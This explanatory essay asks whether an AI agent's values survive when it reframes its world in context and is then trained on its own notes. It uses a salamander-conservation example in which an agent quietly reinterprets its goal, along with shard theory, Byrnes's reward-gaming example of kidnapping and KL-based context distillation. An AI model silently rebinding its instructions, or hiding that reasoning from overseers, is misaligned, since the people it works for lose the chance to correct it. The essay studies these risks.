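# Training AI models on their own in-context discoveries: do their values keep pace?

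## What does it mean for an AI to change its ontology in context and then train on the result?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Companies now run such models as agents, which work on a task for hours, search through data, keep notes and act on what they find. An agent can reach a conclusion that nobody taught it, and sometimes that conclusion is a new set of categories for the thing it is working on, rather than one more fact. Developers can then train the model on the text it produced, so that the next version starts out with the new categories. What happens to the model's goals is much less clear, because people defined those goals using the old categories.

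### Weights, context and training

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The input is everything in the context window, including the instructions, any documents the model has opened, and the conversation and its own reasoning so far. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

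Training changes the weights. Write θ for all of them together. For a piece of training text, the loss L(θ) measures how badly the model predicted it, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

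θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. Developers run it first on an enormous amount of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller amount of chosen material (fine-tuning).

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language-model agent's policy is the model itself, π_θ(action | context). A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. It may come from an automatic test, a human rater or another model. Reinforcement learning takes gradient steps that make highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers use it to teach both skills and values. For example, if raters repeatedly give deceptive answers low scores, training makes such answers less likely.

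The policy π_θ(action | context) depends on both the weights θ and the context. Adding a page of notes to the context may produce quite different behaviour from the same weights. So when a model reasons its way to a new view of things, or picks one up from its own notes, this involves no loss, reward or gradient update.

The new view is also fragile, because it exists only in the context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how models might keep learning after release, compares the situation to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones. A model can use every word of a 128,000-token context, which holds about as much as a 300-page book, but it has no way to store any of it in its weights, and the contents are lost when the session ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly notes that a model won't remember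 tomorrow what a user explains to it today unless the system around it keeps a record. Just as amnesiac patients rely on diaries and whiteboards, agents rely on memory files and summaries, which the surrounding software loads into the context at the start of the next session.

### Ontologies and ontological crises

An ontology is the set of things and categories an agent uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc asks what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology with a better one. He treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world by how desirable it is. But the rule takes states of the agent's *model* as its input, so if the model changes, the rule may no longer have any valid input.

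His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers can state that goal in terms of moving atoms, because the atoms' motion determines the temperature, which determines the utility. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them. If so, the agent faces an ontological crisis: its goal no longer refers to anything in the model it uses to plan, even though the region is as warm as before. Before it can plan again, the agent has to work out what the old goal refers to in the new ontology, a step called rebinding below.

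One way to avoid this problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its own inputs, for example as maximising the number on its reward channel. Those inputs stay the same whatever model of the world the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those.

De Blanc tried a different approach on a toy case, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc looked for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that he could apply the old utility function U to the translated states. He also needed a second map in the other direction, and he chose the pair that let each model stand in for the other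 as closely as possible. This meant translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, translating the result back, and comparing it with the direct prediction. He measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another, both for what the agent would see and for how it would move. A simple search, run ten times, found a good map. It matched the right-hand end of the new corridor to the right-hand end of the old one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

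This example is an easy case for the method, though, because the goal was at an end of the corridor and the agent can see the ends. The middle square of the new corridor mapped about half and half onto the two middle squares of the old one. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new middle square a value of roughly a half. Whether that value is right depends on what the person who set the goal wanted, and neither model of the corridor includes that information.

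Unlike de Blanc's agents, language models have no hand-written utility function. Whatever goals they have come from tendencies in their weights and the wording of their instructions. A language model therefore seems unlikely to stop when it faces an ontological crisis. It would probably continue, interpreting the old instruction in whatever way came most naturally in its context. This reinterpretation could happen within half a sentence of reasoning, without anyone noticing.

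### A new fact and a new ontology

Most of what an agent learns does not threaten its goal in this way. De Blanc distinguishes an agent's uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a given model, from its uncertainty about which model is correct. For example, an agent whose task is to protect every species in a region might learn that a frog species survives in a valley where everyone thought it was extinct. The agent now has one more species to protect, but its instruction still means the same thing.

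Now suppose the same agent spends some weeks on survey and genome data for a group of salamanders. The conservation agency that runs the agent lists them as five species, spread along a mountain range. The agent finds no gaps between them. Each population breeds with its neighbours, the genetic differences build up gradually from one end of the range to the other, and any line between two of the "species" could just as well be drawn ten kilometres further on. The agent writes in its notes that the populations grade into one another and that the five names don't correspond to anything in the data. This is an ontological shift, because the agent has changed the categories themselves and not only the beliefs it states in terms of them.

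What does "protect every species" ask for now? There are at least two candidates:

- **Reading A:** keep each distinct population alive.
- **Reading B:** maximise the total genetic variety that survives, and let some populations go if necessary.

With unlimited money, the readings would hardly differ in practice. But suppose the budget is tight, and the two populations at the ends of the range carry many gene variants found nowhere else, while the three in the middle mostly share the same ones. An agent following A would spread the money over all five populations, while an agent following B would concentrate it on the two at the ends and one in the middle, and abandon the other two.

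The agent's training favoured A because, over many tasks, raters had marked down plans that gave up on a population, and gradient steps had built that preference into the weights. But in its notes the agent reasons that populations are no more real as units than species turned out to be, and that the agency must have cared about the variety all along, so it settles on B.

The notes now contain an in-context discovery, meaning a conclusion or concept that the model reached in its working text while its weights stayed fixed. They also contain a rebinding, which has much less support. The genome data may well establish that the populations grade into one another, but they give no reason to choose B over A.

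No rater scored the choice of B, and no gradient step followed it. Earlier training did influence the choice, because the weights produced the reasoning. But that influence came from a preference formed on cases with cleanly separated species, and here it was too weak to make the agent choose A. If the agency closes the session and keeps nothing, a fresh copy of the agent will start with five species and a leaning towards A. If the agency keeps the notes file, any later session that loads it will start with both the continuum and B.

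### Why developers would train on the discovery

A notes file already carries the discovery forward, so it isn't obvious why anyone would also train the model on it. The case for doing so is part of a wider discussion of continual learning. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of essays, Subramani and Arike call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. They call it an *effective* one to the extent that the updates keep coming, that it gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and that it doesn't lose old abilities. The updates can go into the context, a memory bank, the agent's tools, or the scaffold (the program that calls the model and feeds it text) instead of the weights. By this definition, an agent with a notes file is already a continual learner, though a weak one.

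Subramani and Arike think that some parts of effective continual learning probably need weight updates, because language models seem bad at handling a lot of interrelated complexity that exists only in their context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests this is because learning in context probably recombines representations the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new abstractions. Notes also take up room in every session and use computation each time the model reads them, while a weight update reaches every copy of the model at once.

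Training that makes an in-context discovery part of the weights is called consolidation. For many real tasks the right learning signal is unclear, and indiscriminate training on an agent's experience can damage abilities as easily as it creates them. Subramani and Arike say this is why developers haven't widely adopted consolidation for frontier systems. Some developers do use it, however. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has used reinforcement learning on data from its users' sessions to update its Composer model as often as every five hours.

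Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of notes. He imagines a long series of competent adults from before linear algebra existed. Each works for one hour and then loses the job, but may leave notes for the next person. Their task is to invent the whole subject, including matrices, bases, rank, determinants, eigenvectors and dual spaces. Byrnes thinks they would fail, however many people took part and however good their notes were, because a newcomer would need far more than an hour to learn so many interlocking concepts well enough to add to them.

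The analogy depends on how slowly people read. A person needs weeks with eigenvectors before they feel natural, while a model takes in the equivalent of a long book at once. People disagree about whether the model is then fluent in the book's ideas or can only look them up. But if Byrnes is even roughly right, developers who want agents to build on their own discoveries will have to train those discoveries into the weights.

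Byrnes himself makes a stronger claim, that language models can't do open-ended learning at all. By this he means what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, inventing fields and then building further fields on them without outside help. If he's wrong, he expects that success would require continual weight updates, with the model's own ideas making up an ever larger share of its training data and its good character weakening as that share grows. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that the real learning in such a system would happen in the code that assembles the data and updates the weights in a loop, and that a model wouldn't become capable of open-ended learning by imitating human learners.

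### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

Mathematics offers a partial test of that belief. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the number at 372. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the argument rests on a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of writing information redundantly so that a few spot checks can expose errors. The proof's code was neither of the two that Moshkovitz named for comparison.

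OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Etingof and Gerovitch's *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) puts the time for a decent, sometimes excellent, result at under an hour, with little or no human help.

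So a model can form a new concept within one session and use it to complete a hard argument. This is evidence against the view that a few hours in a context window can't produce anything really new. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's parade, because his workers start with no exposure to the subject, whereas OpenAI's model had learned decades of complexity theory in training and needed to go one step beyond it.

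The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case for him. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it, along with a generalisation, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length, with a timeline of advances that runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Six weeks of advances leading to one proof do start to look like sustained building. Alpöge supplied much of the continuity by setting the direction (combining two ideas that were both present in a toy setting) and finding the right analogue of that setting. By his account, Claude far outpaced him from there.

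Even so, this work was on one fixed statement. A field also needs definitions that other people reuse and some shared sense of which questions are worth asking. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to distil the ideas in that proof for themselves. Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026) describes problem solving as only a proxy for the more valuable long-term goals of mathematics, and notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with massive computation.

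This gap may not last long. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, argued in August that models couldn't yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics because, given their speed, they would already have produced far more results. He also expected his remarks to date quickly, and OpenAI's batch of proofs arrived eight weeks later. The proofs contain new constructions, but they don't yet show a model building up a field, layer upon layer, without human help. Byrnes's strong claim hasn't been refuted, but it is harder to defend than it was in the spring.

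The salamander case requires only one new concept, not a new field, and current models are plainly capable of reaching one within a few weeks of work on a single task. Tao attributes AI's rapid progress in mathematics partly to proofs being objectively verifiable. The salamander case is only partly verifiable. Fresh samples from the mountains could confirm or refute the claim that the populations grade into one another, but no amount of sampling would show the agency whether its agent was right to move from A to B.

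Suppose the developers consolidate anyway, by fine-tuning the next version on the agent's notes, reasoning and plans. The gradualist argument holds that learned values keep pace with a learned world model because both change together in small training steps. Here, the agent's picture of the world changed before the first step, and the training text already incorporates B. Does gradient descent then adjust the values too, or only copy a rebinding the agent has already made?

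## Why would values keep pace with a world model during ordinary training?

The gradualist argument comes mostly from shard theory, an account of how learning forms values in people and in neural networks. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and a few other alignment researchers developed it around 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, such as an urge to eat pretzels when a bag is in reach. On this view, an agent has many shards instead of one utility function, and training strengthens or weakens them gradually. A collection of shards can therefore fail in part and recover with further training, whereas de Blanc's agent had a single formula that either applied to the new model or didn't.

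### Many ontologies at once

Pope's version, set out in an online comment, is that a person or an AI has a distribution over many possible ontologies rather than a single one, and draws on whichever seems to suit the circumstances. An engineer might treat a steel beam as one solid object when deciding where to put it, and as a lattice of atoms when asking why it cracked.

Pope's own example is learning quantum mechanics. The student's distribution spreads to cover a new region while the classical part stays in use, so the quantum ontology doesn't replace the classical one. This spreading happens throughout learning, so a learner's values have had to keep up with it from the start, and Pope thinks they usually do. He thinks this explains why physicists keep their values when they learn quantum mechanics. Our ancestors never faced a discovery like it, so evolution had no chance to give us a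 special procedure for such cases, and ordinary learning must be enough.

Pope also describes what happens when old values give poor guidance. Someone choosing a charity may get no help from rules like "don't steal", and so may try classical utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total happiness. Because utilitarianism also applies to situations the old rules already cover, the person looks for cases where the two conflict, and each time amends the new principle, restricts it to certain situations or gives it up. He regards this as the core of moral philosophy and expects many trained AI systems to do something similar. But it requires deliberately looking for conflicts, which an agent in the middle of a task may never do.

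### Turner's diamond story

Pope says little about the mechanism that would keep a value attached to the right thing. Turner describes one in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about training a robot that cares about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and made up the details so that readers could see where the plan might break. Even then, he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from such a robot.

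In the story, a network first learns to predict a huge collection of images, text and other data, and to imitate people moving around in simulations. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage, the network has a concept of a diamond, meaning an internal pattern of activity that is strong when a diamond is present.

Next the developers put the network in charge of a robot. They reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object put in the diamond's place. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the network treats the rewarded cases differently from the penalised ones. The easiest way to do this is to connect the network's existing diamond concept to its existing routine for walking up to objects. This creates a simple shard that makes the robot approach a nearby diamond. Nobody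 has to define how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count, because the robot heads for whatever activates the concept most strongly, and typical diamonds do that.

The robot then moves on to harder tasks, playing chess and solving mazes, and each task ends near a diamond, with a reward. Meanwhile the predictive training continues, so the network keeps forming new concepts, some of which may be "alien" ones that no human would use. Turner thinks the rewards prevent these from eventually taking control of the robot's behaviour. The robot reached the diamond because its diamond concept guided its decisions, so the update strengthens that concept's influence on its behaviour. The update doesn't strengthen an alien concept that played no part in those decisions. In his terms, the diamond concept "gradient starves" its rivals. They may still help the network predict, but they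 don't come to control what it pursues.

Turner adds that a robot clever enough to understand its own training would also protect its values on purpose. This is a separate mechanism that only starts to work late in training.

### How a concept can starve its rivals

A small calculation shows how this could work. Let d be the activity of the diamond concept and a the activity of an alien one, and let w_d and w_a be the weights that connect them to the action "approach". Suppose the robot approaches with probability

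p = σ(w_d d + w_a a), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

If approaching earns a reward of 1 and staying away earns nothing, the expected reward is p. The gradient for the alien concept's weight is then

∂p/∂w_a = a · p(1 − p).

At the start, both weights are zero, so p is 0.5 and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. Suppose training raises w_d until w_d d = 5. The robot then approaches 99.3% of the time, and the factor falls to about 0.0066. An alien concept that appears at this point gets a push about 38 times weaker than it would have got at the start.

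So the order of learning matters a lot. If both concepts had been present and equally active from the start, their weights would have grown together. The starvation lasts only while the diamond concept keeps earning the reward. In any type of case where it fails, p is no longer close to 1, the factor rises again, and the weight of a rival that does better there can grow quickly. This is useful if the diamond concept was wrong, but harmful if the reward was wrong.

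Real networks may not behave like this toy model. One commenter on Turner's post suspected that the order of learning matters less as networks grow, because each weight then moves very little and gradient descent strengthens every input that would have helped. The network would then rely on a mix of concepts instead of mainly the earliest one. The commenter also found it "too good to be true" that the ways in which gradient descent departs from ideal statistical learning would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the mechanism to fail. Another reader wondered whether starvation happens at all, or whether only the agent's own desire to keep its diamond concept would prevent a drift towards more alien and more effective concepts. In that case, the agent's values would be unprotected until it was capable enough to protect them itself.

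### What the argument needs

Neither Pope nor Turner lists the circumstances in which values keep pace with a world model. Their accounts seem to rely on four conditions, though a shard theorist might divide them up differently:

- Training includes a value signal during the shift. Some part of it rewards or corrects what the model pursues, and not only what it predicts.
- The computations that carry the old value are active in the cases that produce the updates.
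- The ontology changes in small steps.
- The signal tells the intended rebinding from its rivals.

Suppose Turner's developers stopped giving rewards after the mazes but continued the predictive training. Gradient descent would reshape the diamond concept in whatever way improved the predictions, and the link between that concept and the robot's behaviour would survive only by luck. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the same danger in language models. A model's refusal of harmful requests depends on the same weights that later learning changes, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget its safety training.

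A value signal can also cause problems. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers an AI with two learning processes, one for its world model and one for its desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only the world model, while finding a new activity pleasant changes the desires. If developers switch off the second process, the desires stay fixed while the world model keeps changing, and the AI faces ontological crises. If they leave it running, the desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback could learn to get that feedback by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes has no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison". The gradualist therefore needs a value signal during the shift that is accurate enough for the AI to follow closely without doing harm.

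Even an accurate reward can fail to update the value that needs adjusting. In the calculation above, the gradient for w_d is d · p(1 − p), which is zero whenever the diamond concept is inactive. Pope makes a similar point with an imaginary network of three layers, which specialise in manipulating people, solving mathematical problems and helping people. If credit goes only to the layer that did the work, rewards for mathematics never change the values in the helping layer. Such a network could rebuild much of its world model while doing mathematics and leave its values about people unchanged. Those values would be applied to the new ontology only later, all at once. Turner avoids the problem by placing a diamond at the end of every task. Real credit assignment is also much noisier than in Pope's example, as he acknowledges, so the values in the helping layer would probably still adjust somewhat.

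Small steps matter because after a slight change in its concepts, the robot still heads for nearly the right objects, and the next few rewards can correct it. Turner's open questions include a case where this might fail. His robot begins by thinking of itself as a body in a room, then realises that it is a program running across a server farm. It used to value being near diamonds, but now it is unclear whether "near" means near its body or near the servers, and the old shard might not activate at all. Turner expects that more thinking will resolve the question, but he doesn't resolve it in the story. A low learning rate wouldn't help much, because the robot could realise this in a single line of reasoning between updates.

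Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a reason to expect few large jumps. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and its alignment fails to follow, much as human abilities grew far beyond anything evolution had selected for. Pope argues that the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. The animals of one generation carry out many billions of learning steps between them, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, leaving only a slight shift in the population's traits. Human abilities took off once culture let people pass on what they had learned. Ordinary AI training already keeps the product of every step, so it can't make a similar jump by starting to keep what was previously lost. This is a good argument about pretraining, but it fits less well with agents that learn a lot in context and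 lose it when the session closes. Those agents are in much the same position as Pope's animals, and consolidation would let them keep what they learn, as culture did for humans, so it could cause a similar jump.

### When the old goal has no answer

Even if training meets the other three conditions, the new ontology may allow several readings of the old goal, and the reward may not favour any of them. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, shows this with a very small ontological shift. An agent has learned to make diamonds from carbon-12, the common form of carbon. Its training marked carbon-12 diamonds as good, and other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements as bad. The agent then gets some carbon-13, which is slightly heavier. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like a different element, and both policies fit every example it has seen.

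Armstrong concludes that the question can't be answered from the old goal alone, and that any method that gives an answer relies on an extra assumption. The missing information can come from outside that goal. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, for example, carbon-13 will do. An agent that also loves beauty might accept it, while one obsessed with purity might not. If the designers have preferences about how the goal should extend to new cases, the agent should follow them.

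A gradualist can reply that Turner's robot doesn't consult a definition. A carbon-13 diamond looks like a diamond, so it activates the robot's diamond concept and the robot walks up to it. Pope would add that human values never had exact definitions either. He thinks a value covers a range of possible versions, and that an AI can be usefully aligned if its range overlaps with ours. Both replies help predict what a network will do, but they don't show that its choice is the one people wanted, because the network's sense of similarity is an extra assumption of the type Armstrong describes. Hardly anyone would mind how the robot classified carbon-13 diamonds, but in the salamander case an AI would abandon different animals depending on which reading it followed.

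John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's story that flawed rewards make this harder. If people sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, the concept "looks like a diamond to humans" predicts reward better than "diamond" does, and training will favour it. Turner thought that occasional errors would leave the diamond shard in place and add a weak second one. Pope expected many overlapping diamond shards, which would make the robot prefer nicely cut stones to raw slabs. Wentworth replied that having many shards doesn't protect against a flaw that most of them share.

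He also noticed that no reward in the story depends on making diamonds. A robot that likes being close to diamonds would earn the same rewards as one that wants more diamonds to exist, and it might come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner agreed that developers could add rewards for making diamonds, though he expected the robot to want to make them anyway. Someone had to notice the ambiguity before anyone could fix it, and an agent that invents its own categories will create ambiguities its developers have never considered.

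### Whether the robot would care about diamonds at all

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is far more pessimistic about alignment, doubts that the robot would have the right value in the first place. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he argues that tasks hard enough to make the robot intelligent would also reward many goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He argues that the goals that did concern diamonds would only loosely match the intended one, like an attraction to glitter or to stones cut in a certain style.

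Soares thinks the real trouble starts when the robot reflects on itself and tries to reconcile all this. He points out that most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or might dismiss the reluctance to kill at close range as a mere reflex, so the strength of a feeling doesn't tell us whether it will survive reflection.

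Turner replied that the robot could be attracted to glitter and still have a diamond shard. If the diamond shard is strong when the robot starts to reflect, it will weigh against any plan that leads to fewer diamonds, including a plan to stop caring about them. He accepted that the shard might fail to form properly, and saw this as a problem for research. Another commenter thought that reflection would favour the shards most closely involved in planning, such as an urge to do science or to seek power. People can see their craving for ice cream as a quirk to plan around, without believing that eating ice cream is fundamentally good. A reflective robot might come to see its pull towards diamonds the same way.

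Part of this dispute is about the standard for success. Soares wants to know how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one chosen objective. He contrasts this with "a pile of kludges that careens around at the whims of reflection and happenstance" in *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*. Turner never tried to meet that standard, and considers a pure diamond maximiser unnatural and extremely hard to build. The gradualist argument needs only Turner's looser standard, because it claims only that values survive in a recognisable form. Soares's point about reflection still damages that argument, because an agent can reorganise its values by thinking about them, even while it receives no reward.

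Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, notes that pretraining on human text gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so those concepts are more likely to shape its motives. By contrast, natural selection couldn't aim humans directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models are strange underneath, and puts much of his hope in the idea that an AI can reliably refuse to go rogue without having exactly the right values. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models grasped what it means to be good. If so, Soares was too quick to call niceness unnatural. But these models still describe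 the world largely in human concepts, so they are weaker evidence that a model's values would survive a move to concepts of its own.

### Physics students and believers

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that if an agent states its goals in terms of its ontology, the concepts it uses to describe the world, then the goals will change when growing intelligence changes the ontology. On this view, an AI that wanted paperclips would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and a rough human notion of bent wire, which would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't have to. Both sides of the debate also appeal to people, because they are the only minds we have watched go through many changes of ontology.

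One reader objected that humans easily keep their goals through such changes, since physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Another answered that it depends on the shift, because gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful, perfectly good creator can change what people live for. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Ontological Crisis* also uses the example of a believer who loses faith, who may then find old goals obsolete or even meaningless and have to rebuild a set of preferences.

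Whether a discovery disrupts someone's values depends on whether it removes something those values refer to, rather than on how much it changes their picture of the world. Quantum mechanics changed the description of matter about as much as any discovery has, and on one reading it replaces the single history of the universe with a branching tree of them. But students who learn it keep their old concepts of friendship and good painting, because they don't define them in terms of particles. Losing one's faith can leave physics exactly as it was, but a believer who was honest because God commanded it has lost what that value referred to. Even then, the discovery doesn't settle which values to keep. Someone who gives up ancestor worship might keep all the same values without the old justification, honour the ancestors in a more abstract sense, or drop whatever the worship had distorted.

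The students also keep getting feedback that trains their values. On the evening after the lecture they eat with friends, enjoy it, and want to do it again. Whatever they now believe about matter, their brains go on learning from food, company and embarrassment, in situations where their old values are active. A language model that changes its ontology halfway through a session gets no comparable feedback until someone trains it again.

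## How does context distillation move a discovery from the prompt into the weights?

The simplest way to train the model again is context distillation, which uses the model's own behaviour as the target. A developer loads the notes into the context, records how the model responds, and trains a copy to respond that way without the notes. Researchers call the model with the notes the teacher and the copy without them the student, although both usually start with identical weights. In the salamander case, the teacher is the agent with its notes file open, so it treats the salamanders as a continuum of populations and mostly follows reading B. The student is the agent as it was before the survey, which sorts them into five species and leans towards reading A.

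### A method that began with values

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation at Anthropic while trying to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 fictional conversations in which an AI assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the model's behaviour but, like a notes file, it took up context space and required extra compute every time the model used it.

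Training on the text of the conversations would have had a different effect from putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts that 64 comes next. A model trained on the list learns to treat such lists as common, but it doesn't predict that 64 will appear straight away. So they trained the model to make the same predictions on a large body of other text as it would have made with the conversations in its context.

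Among the larger models, the distilled version produced about as little toxic text as the prompted one. People preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, so distillation probably made the model slightly worse. None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, yet large models did better on tests of harmlessness when they had the prompt. They had apparently inferred a character from the conversations, and distillation could make that character permanent. Askell and colleagues suggested that repeated rounds of distillation might give a model a "long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

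So context distillation transferred values from the start. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) then showed that it works for many other things. In one experiment, the teacher saw full instructions and examples for each of ten language tasks, while the student saw only the raw input and had to work out what to do with it. Distillation raised the student's score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with the teacher's 43.4.

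In another experiment, the teacher added eight-digit numbers step by step. Snell and colleagues deleted those steps and trained the student to give the final answer directly. This saves computation but removes the reasoning that a person could check. If developers treated the salamander notes the same way, the student would learn to write plans that follow B without learning to write out the argument for B. Someone who later read the student's reasoning might find no sign that the agent had reinterpreted its instruction.

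Later distillation can overwrite earlier distillation, so a bad rebinding need not be permanent. Snell and colleagues taught a student to associate four tasks with index numbers, shuffled the numbers, and distilled again. When each task came only with its own type of text, the student partly ignored the number and went by the text, scoring 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. The score with a wrong number should be low, and it fell to 16% when they mixed the texts across tasks. What a student learns to respond to therefore depends on the range of practice tasks. A student that practised B only on salamanders might apply it only to salamanders, or to every conservation plan it writes, and we couldn't tell which from its scores on salamander tasks.

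### What the loss measures

Context distillation needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is KL divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare his two corridors. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same options y, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum.

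Forward KL, written KL(teacher || student), is large when the teacher often does something the student hardly ever does. Training to minimize it therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do. Reverse KL, written KL(student || teacher), is large when the student often does something the teacher hardly ever does, so minimizing it pushes the student to drop those habits, even if it ends up with only some of the teacher's.

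Suppose the salamander agent is drafting a plan, and the only choice that matters is between A and B. Without the notes, the student chooses A with probability 0.9. With the notes, the teacher chooses A with probability 0.2. Then

reverse KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats,

forward KL = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats.

Both reach zero only when the student also gives A a probability of 0.2.

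The size of each update shows the same thing. Write the student's probability of A as p = σ(s), with the same function σ as in the diamond calculation, and the teacher's as q. The gradient with respect to s is p − q for forward KL, which is 0.7 here. For reverse KL it is

p(1 − p) [ ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) ],

which is about 0.32. Forward KL therefore pushes about twice as hard at the start, but both pushes continue until p equals q.

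No term in these formulas depends on what the agency wanted. If A and B were swapped, so that the notes argued just as confidently for A and the student preferred B, the loss and updates would be the same. A low loss therefore shows that the student has copied the teacher, but it is no evidence that the rebinding was right.

The loss also doesn't distinguish between the well-supported continuum and the doubtful move to B. Both change the teacher's predictions, so the student learns both. How strongly it learns each one depends on how far the teacher's probabilities differ from its own, and a model can assign high probability to a poorly supported choice.

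The teacher in this example had at least a little uncertainty, since it still chose A one time in five. A student that can match the teacher exactly will keep that uncertainty. But a plan is a long text with many possible versions, and a student with limited capacity or training may not match the whole distribution. Reverse KL could then favour a student that always writes type B plans and so loses the teacher's uncertainty.

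### Distilling lessons the model wrote itself

In the original method, the student trains on fixed text that it didn't write, usually the teacher's own answers. Once in use, however, it has to continue from its own words, including its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write the practice text. Their loss is

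L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ].

Here x is a task, c is the context to absorb, y is an answer the student wrote without c, and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. E is the average over tasks and answers. In each round, the student answers a batch of tasks. The teacher reads the context, the task and the student's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position without generating any text. The program then adds up the reverse KL, using the student's 256 most probable tokens at each position, and takes a gradient step.

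Ye and colleagues used this to make models learn from their own experience, in three stages. In the extraction stage, the model solves a problem, rereads its solution and writes down a few lessons, all without seeing the correct answer. In the accumulation stage, a program joins the lessons from up to 30 problems into one long context. In the consolidation stage, on-policy distillation trains that context into the weights over 50 steps of 128 examples each.

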